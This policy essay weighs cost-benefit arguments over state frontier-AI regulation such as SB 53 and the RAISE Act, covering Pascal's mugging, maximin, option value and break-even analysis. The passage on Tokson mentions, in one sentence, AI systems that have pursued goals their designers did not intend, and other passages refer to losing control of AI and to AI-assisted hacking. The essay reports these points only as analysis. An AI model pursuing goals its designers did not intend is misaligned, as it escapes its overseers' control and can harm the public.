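Free-market writers would say they have always worried more about opportunity costs than about paperwork. The fullest statement of this concern is a Cato paper by Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine 2025) counts both the output that a rule forfeits in the short run and the products that never appear because of it in the long run. This is the right way to think about the cost, but these losses are hard to measure, and Levine's evidence comes from other kinds of rules.

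His most relevant evidence is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined how Europe's 2018 privacy law affected the Google Play store. They found that about a third of apps left the market and the number of new apps fell by half. This is strong evidence that a technology rule can drive products off the market. But the law applied to app makers of every size, many of which earned little and could not afford to comply. SB 53 and the final RAISE place their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, which are unlikely to abandon a frontier model over a few thousand hours of compliance work. The study applies better to the version of RAISE that New York passed in June 2025, which covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

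Levine also cites a study of entry regulation and the profits of established firms to argue that complex rules favour companies with large legal departments. That is a real concern for licensing. A revenue threshold, though, puts the duties on established firms and mostly exempts their smaller rivals. A company approaching $500 million in revenue might have some reason to stay below the threshold, but the paperwork seems far too cheap to make that worthwhile.

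Levine also compares Europe with the United States. The seven largest American technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 venture capital investment in American startups was 165% greater. He calls European regulation "a key culprit". It may well be one, but the comparison can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of Europe's smaller capital markets, many languages and national differences in company law. America's lead also began long before the privacy law or the EU's AI Act.

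The evidence most relevant to frontier AI is an article Levine cites about American companies slowing their European launches. It suggests that a rule on a few developers could hurt many other people, since thousands of smaller firms build products on frontier models and would lose access too. But the EU AI Act is much broader than SB 53, and no study he cites measures the effect of a rule limited to frontier developers.

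He points to forecasts that AI will add between 2% and 10% to world output. These forecasts give the cost of a rule only if someone also estimates how much of the gain the rule would prevent. Even a tiny share could matter. If AI raised output by 7% in a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, a rule that prevented one-thousandth of the gain would cost $2.1 billion a year. If it prevented one-millionth, the cost would be $2.1 million. Which of these is closer to the truth matters far more than any estimate of paperwork, but nobody in this debate has offered evidence that would settle it.

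### What supporters say about the costs

Supporters mostly reply that the duties are light and that responsible companies already perform them. Salib (2025), a legal scholar who is sceptical of most AI regulation, defends RAISE and SB 1047 in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He points out that the bills prescribed no particular safety measure, so companies could choose the precautions that interfered least with their work. The bills also barred private lawsuits and capped penalties. Salib thinks many objections to them, such as vague wording or limited enforcement budgets, would apply to almost any law.

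Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored RAISE, likewise expected most companies to change little. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he compares the bill with the cybersecurity rules that New York imposed on financial firms in 2017 and extended to other businesses in 2019. Those rules also required firms to have a security programme, document it and report breaches, and Wall Street did not leave. That Wall Street stayed is weak evidence about cost, since a rule can be expensive without driving an industry out of the state. As evidence that the rules work, Bores cites cases and settlements the attorney general has won, which show that the state enforces the rules but not that breaches became rarer.

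If companies already do what a law requires, its costs and benefits should both be small. Bores argues that competition will weaken voluntary practices. On this view, a company that spends six months testing a model will lose customers to a rival that spends three, and will test less next time. The law is then valuable because it stops companies from cutting precautions they take today. But it also costs more than today's practice suggests, because companies lose the savings they would have made by cutting those precautions. An analyst has to use the same assumption about what companies would do without the law when estimating both its costs and its benefits.

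Compliance should become cheaper, because AI can already do much of the drafting and record-keeping that Rinehart's models priced as human work in 2025. Legislators who worry about acting too early could write a duty that takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work.

### Evidence of harm

An assessment of harms needs to distinguish what a model can do in a test, what has gone wrong outside one, and how much damage followed. Bores calls the risks "concrete" and mentions students without science training who used chatbots to identify, in under an hour, viruses capable of causing a pandemic. That is a claim about capability, and judging how much risk the chatbots added would also require knowing how students with only a search engine would have done.

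Rinehart replies in City Journal that the real danger lies in access to the materials for a weapon, so policy should concentrate on those. This is reasonable for pathogens and bombs, and an impact analysis should include tighter control of materials among its alternatives. But controlling materials doesn't help with hacking, where an attacker needs little more than a computer.

The evidence of AI's hacking capability includes Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Before Mythos appeared, Bores wrote that AI tools were helping to cut the time needed to turn a software flaw into a working attack from weeks to minutes.

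An analyst could use evidence like this to estimate how much cheaper and faster attacks might become. The analyst would still need to know how often criminals could get such a model without its safeguards, how often defenders would stop them, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Defenders can also use the same models to find weaknesses first, which counts against restricting them. The federal reporting rule would have given officials more evidence about what models can do. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS wanted developers' own test results on software vulnerabilities, biological weapons and self-replication.

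Bores's closest example to an incident involves Hexstrike-AI, a tool for defensive security testing. Within hours of its release, people on the dark web were discussing how to use it to attack unpatched flaws in business software. This happened outside a test and shows that some people wanted to misuse the tool, but Bores names no company that was breached. RAISE and SB 53 regulate the developers of frontier models, so an analyst would also have to show that misuse of a tool like this depended on such a model.

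Bores writes that cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure, can easily cost more than $1 billion. His figure is for cyberattacks in general, and he gives no case in which a frontier model caused a loss of that size. An analyst can use past attacks to estimate roughly what one costs, but not how many more of them AI will cause. The expected loss would be $100 million a year if frontier models led to one extra $1 billion attack every ten years, but $1 million a year if they led to one every thousand years.

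None of these examples meets Frazier's standard of "proven harms", because none identifies a victim. They also fail the strict version of Thierer's list, since they don't show that a catastrophic attack is highly probable, and victims can recover from many attacks. They fit OMB's 2020 guidance better, because an attack on a known kind of software flaw is a fairly specific risk.

Broughel wants proof of a systemic problem, but he makes an exception for software that helps people make pathogens, even if no one has released a pathogen yet. If he applied the same reasoning to hacking, a model with the abilities reported for Mythos would count as serious evidence, and he would then have to judge how likely a devastating attack is.

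## Whether ordinary impact analysis can handle catastrophic risk

There is no agreed estimate of the probability of a devastating AI-assisted attack, or of people losing control of an AI system altogether. Another reason Broughel has doubts about using cost-benefit analysis for existential risks is that almost any cost can look worth bearing for a small chance of preventing the end of humanity.

### Pascal's mugging

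Broughel calls this trap "Pascal's mugging", after a 2009 story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fortune. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger offers $200 billion, the expected return is $200, so Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is even smaller, the mugger can offer more. Broughel worries that people who want AI rules can do the same by naming a bigger catastrophe.

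To avoid "being bankrupted while chasing phantom risks", he would put the cost-benefit calculation aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He expects most such arguments to fail this test, but accepts that there may be good reasons to spend heavily when one passes. But nobody can prove in advance that a rule will prevent something that has never happened. Broughel generally prefers to wait and see. He concedes that this "may not work for existential risks", but presumes that there would be early signs of trouble.

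His substitutes for cost-benefit analysis only partly help. Cost-effectiveness analysis can show which of two ways of reducing a risk is cheaper, but not whether either is worth the cost. Risk-risk analysis might compare the danger of advanced AI with a danger Broughel raises, that a pause would hold back careful companies while North Korea or a group of hackers caught up. That worry is reasonable, but to weigh it an analyst would need probabilities for both dangers, which nobody has.

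AI risk is a Pascal's mugging only if the probabilities are small enough. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks without feeling cheated. Thornley (2026) adds that the relevant probability is the chance that a particular action averts the disaster. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% and a rule lowered it by one part in a trillion, a supporter who justified the rule by the size of the catastrophe would still be making the mugger's argument. Thornley thinks that people working on AI safety have a better chance of making a difference than that. A law that binds every large developer presumably has an even better chance, but its supporters have to explain how it would work.

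### Broughel's eight scenarios

Broughel also borrows a framework that Fred Smith, the founder of CEI, developed for the 1990s debate over the Kyoto climate treaty. Smith distinguished prevention, which relies on regulation, from resilience, which relies on markets to make society rich enough to cope with whatever happens. Broughel applies this distinction to eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities. He judges resilience the better strategy in four scenarios, finds that either could be better in the other four, and concludes that resilience should be the default.

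The count is not very informative, because prevention cannot help in any of the four scenarios where resilience does better. AGI is impossible or harmless in two of them, and in the other two it is dangerous but no policy can achieve the desired outcome. The count also depends on how the scenarios are divided, so splitting one into several would change it.

An analyst would have to weight each scenario by its probability and what is at stake. Suppose prevention costs $10 billion and has a 1% chance of averting a $10 trillion loss, but otherwise achieves nothing. Resilience is the better choice in 99 cases out of 100, yet the expected benefit of prevention is $100 billion, ten times its cost. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected benefit would be only $1 billion, and prevention would not be worth its cost.

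It is also odd that Broughel doesn't favour prevention even when the risk is existential and a solution is cheap. His reason is that preventive measures can backfire, which is true of some. But wealth can't help people after they are dead, and Broughel notes that society may get only one chance with an existential risk. Resilience makes more sense for accidents that people survive. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries well prepared for recurring AI accidents could overtake those that won the initial race to develop the technology. Incident reporting would help with that preparation, so a frontier rule can support resilience too.

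### What the ordinary numbers imply

Economists have tried applying standard methods to AI catastrophe, and the results are less extreme than Pascal's mugging would suggest. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use for safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's output per head. His condition for the best level of spending is:

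s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With values he considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

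Jones's full model gives higher figures. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions at random, and the best level averaged 8.1%. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), even 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

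But in 33.1% of the simulations the best amount to spend was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, society should spend nothing. So a small chance of extinction doesn't automatically justify any cost, at least if the analyst values only people already alive, as Jones does in his main results. Pascal's mugging is persuasive in large part because it counts trillions of future people in the loss.

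The weak point in Jones's analysis is that he chose his range of risks, from 0% to 2%, rather than measuring it. He also asks how much to spend on reducing the risk in general, so a legislator can't learn from his answer whether a reporting duty would reduce it. Free-market writers can use the same method, since Jones notes that in his earlier work relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers ordinary mortality.

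Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave out future generations. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1% chance that the average American dies in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of that comes from the AI figure, which they call the most speculative. They argue that the estimates need not be accurate because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value, which is the idea behind break-even analysis.

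### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some critics think policymakers shouldn't wait for usable probabilities. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a Lawfare essay, Tokson (2024) defends maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose leaving a technology alone could bring anything from a $2 trillion gain to a $10 trillion loss, while restricting it could bring anything from a $500 billion gain to a $1 trillion loss. Maximin favours the restriction, and nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

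Tokson limits this to technologies that carry a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, which excludes most of the far-fetched cases that critics of precaution raise. Commentators at AI Snake Oil argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify policy. Tokson replies that governments already act on uncertain risks in climate policy and pandemics, and that if they wait for precise numbers they may act too late. He adds that people can estimate the parts of a risk and multiply them. Ord's 10% estimate, for instance, is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 times a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. Each part has some relevant history, such as AI systems that have already pursued goals their designers didn't intend.

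Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These numbers are far from precise, and researchers in a field may be poor forecasters of its social effects, but the numbers are still hard to call trivial.

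Maximin, applied strictly, rarely gives an answer. SB 1047, the California bill that Tokson supported, would at best have made a catastrophe less likely. The worst outcome was the same with or without the bill, so maximin would have treated the two options as equal. Tokson's actual argument is about probability: regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. He also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judge that the lost benefits of AI would outweigh the harms. This is a form of cost-benefit analysis, though it uses rougher estimates than economists usually prefer.

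### Keeping the numbers and adding reasons

In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) wants government to take catastrophic risks much more seriously but rejects maximin. He gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions of people. A regulator who followed maximin would have to ban it. He and Broughel, both citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, agree that precaution also gives no direction when acting and not acting are both dangerous. Research on new pathogens, for example, might prevent the next pandemic or cause it.

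He goes further and denies that deep uncertainty is a useful idea for policymakers. Someone who says that no one can put a probability on a terrorist attack still decides whether to take the subway, and that decision implies a rough probability. A legislator who votes against an AI rule is likewise betting that the danger is too small to justify it. It seems right that such decisions imply probabilities, but that doesn't make them good estimates. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the main obstacle comes earlier, because analysts can't list the catastrophes that would need probabilities. People tend to imagine only disasters like those they have already seen. The paper proposes that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios to fill out the list.

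Phillips-Robins would therefore have agencies do the cost-benefit analysis but not rely on it alone. One reason is that some risks have "fat tails", meaning that extreme events are far more common than a bell curve implies. The American stock market rose by 50.3% in its best month between 1871 and 2021, whereas the expected maximum under a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16%. If the tail is fat enough, some standard economic models give an infinite expected loss, and the analyst has to choose a cap, which heavily affects the answer.

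Another reason is Pascal's mugging. Phillips-Robins notes that a very uncertain estimate of a huge benefit should only slightly change what a sensible analyst already believed about policies of that type. It may be plausible that a programme will save ten lives, but an estimate of billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. So whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, he wants the agency to make a plausible case in words as well.

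He proposed writing this into Circular A-4 and telling agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below some arbitrary level. Agencies with relevant responsibilities would also send the White House an annual plan for catastrophic risks. The 2003 circular, which is back in force, does not include his amendment, but its provisions for scenarios and break-even analysis would already let an agency follow most of his advice on analysis.

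In *AI Governance*, a Technology Policy Institute paper, Wallsten (2026) argues that the foundations for rigorous analysis of AI governance don't yet exist, and that even the phrase "AI safety" has at least four meanings. If Wallsten is right, a legislature that required rigorous analysis before any frontier rule would in practice impose a moratorium on such rules. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) accepts that unknown probabilities make expected values harder to use, but warns that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way of assessing the loss.

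### What waiting is worth

The advocates' best reply is that regulators can benefit from waiting. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares regulation to a real option, which in finance is a company's right, but not obligation, to make an investment later. A regulator who waits keeps the power to act and may learn whether the problem is real. The International Center for Law & Economics calls this "strategic forbearance".

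An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents $20 billion of harm. If the legislature adopts the rule now and keeps it whatever happens, the expected gain is $2 billion minus $1 billion, or $1 billion. Waiting a year is better if the legislature can find out in that time, at no cost, whether the danger is real and adopt the rule only if it is, because the expected gain is then 10% of $19 billion, or $1.9 billion.

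If half the harm would happen during the year of waiting, the expected gain from waiting falls to 10% of $9 billion, or $900 million, and acting now becomes slightly better. The legislature may also be able to adopt the rule now and repeal it after a year if the danger proves unreal. The expected gain is then $1.9 billion minus a 90% chance of wasting $100 million, or $1.81 billion. That is almost as much as waiting gains in the ideal case, with no exposure to the harm in the meantime.

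*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper (Gibson and Tang 2025), takes this second view of options. It treats a rule as an investment that government can delay, expand, revise or abandon, and recommends erring on the side of caution because the harm could be nearly existential. Free-market writers will doubt that governments often abandon rules, and Broughel warns that old rules pile up. Expiry dates would help, and both Broughel and the International Center for Law & Economics favour them in some form.

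How people learn about the danger also matters. Gans (2024) finds that if regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if society can reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns over time, but find that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Gans's result suits harms like those from a biased hiring tool, where use is a tolerable way to find the fault because the company can withdraw the tool. The case for starting slowly is stronger for harms like a pathogen, which no one can withdraw once it is released.

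Rinehart writes that for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". This is a surprisingly good argument for SB 53's requirement that developers report serious incidents. Waiting is valuable only if information arrives, and developers hold most of that information, so requiring them to report it makes waiting more valuable. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that government should avoid overregulation for now while gaining the information and legal authority to act competently later.

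### A break-even calculation

When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, break-even analysis can calculate how much a rule would have to reduce it to justify the rule's cost. If a rule costs C a year and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the rule must lower the yearly chance of the catastrophe by more than C/L.

A reporting and disclosure rule that applies to 15 companies would cost them about $4.2 million a year in total, using the highest estimate for New York's RAISE bill, 2,810 hours per company at $100.61 an hour. That total is probably too high. If the rule also slowed development, society would bear a further cost, assumed here for comparison to be $10 billion a year. That is about half a percent of the yearly gain if AI raised American output by 7%, or the value of 1,000 lives a year at $10 million each.

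| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Required cut in its yearly chance, paperwork only | Required cut if delay adds $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.42 percentage points | The rule cannot pay |
| $1 trillion | About 1 in 236,000 | 1 percentage point |
| $600 trillion | About 1 in 141 million | About 1 in 60,000 |

SB 53 covers harms starting at roughly $1 billion. If frontier models would otherwise cause one attack of that size every ten years, the paperwork rule has to prevent about 4% of them to break even. If they would cause one every thousand years, the rule's costs exceed its benefits even if it prevents them all. For an attack that causes $1 trillion in losses, equivalent to 100,000 deaths, the required reduction is so small that it is hard to see how a disclosure rule with any effect could fall short. According to Phillips-Robins, the legal scholar Richard Posner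 put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion.

Broughel's worry applies to the last row. Anyone can assert that a useless form lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 141 million, and no data could refute the claim. A break-even figure therefore needs a believable account of how the rule would reduce the risk. An incident-reporting duty, for example, might help officials learn of a failure at one company in time to warn the others. An analyst could check whether companies file useful reports and whether officials act on them, even though the change in the chance of catastrophe is far too small to observe.

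The cost of delay affects the result much more than the cost of paperwork. With the $10 billion for delay included, a supporter who has a $1 trillion loss in mind must believe that the rule cuts the yearly chance of that loss by a full percentage point, so the chance must be at least 1% without the rule. Some people do believe the danger is that high, but this is a much stronger claim than is needed to justify a disclosure rule. Neither state law makes a company wait for approval, so an opponent who includes a large cost of delay should explain what would cause the delay. This is easy to explain for a licence or a ban on release.

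The outcome then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Nobody can demonstrate whether a disclosure rule lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 236,000. If the law requires supporters to prove that it does, the rule fails, however little it costs. An agency working under the 2003 circular has an easier task, because it can present the break-even figure and explain why it thinks the rule will do better.

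The cost of a rule that slows development is about as uncertain as the danger. If the delay cost $100 million a year instead of $10 billion, the reduction in the probability of a $1 trillion loss needed to justify the rule would fall from 1 percentage point to about 0.01 percentage points. Under Thierer's default, supporters must show that the danger is real, but opponents don't have to show that the delay would be costly. An ordinary impact analysis would require evidence for both.
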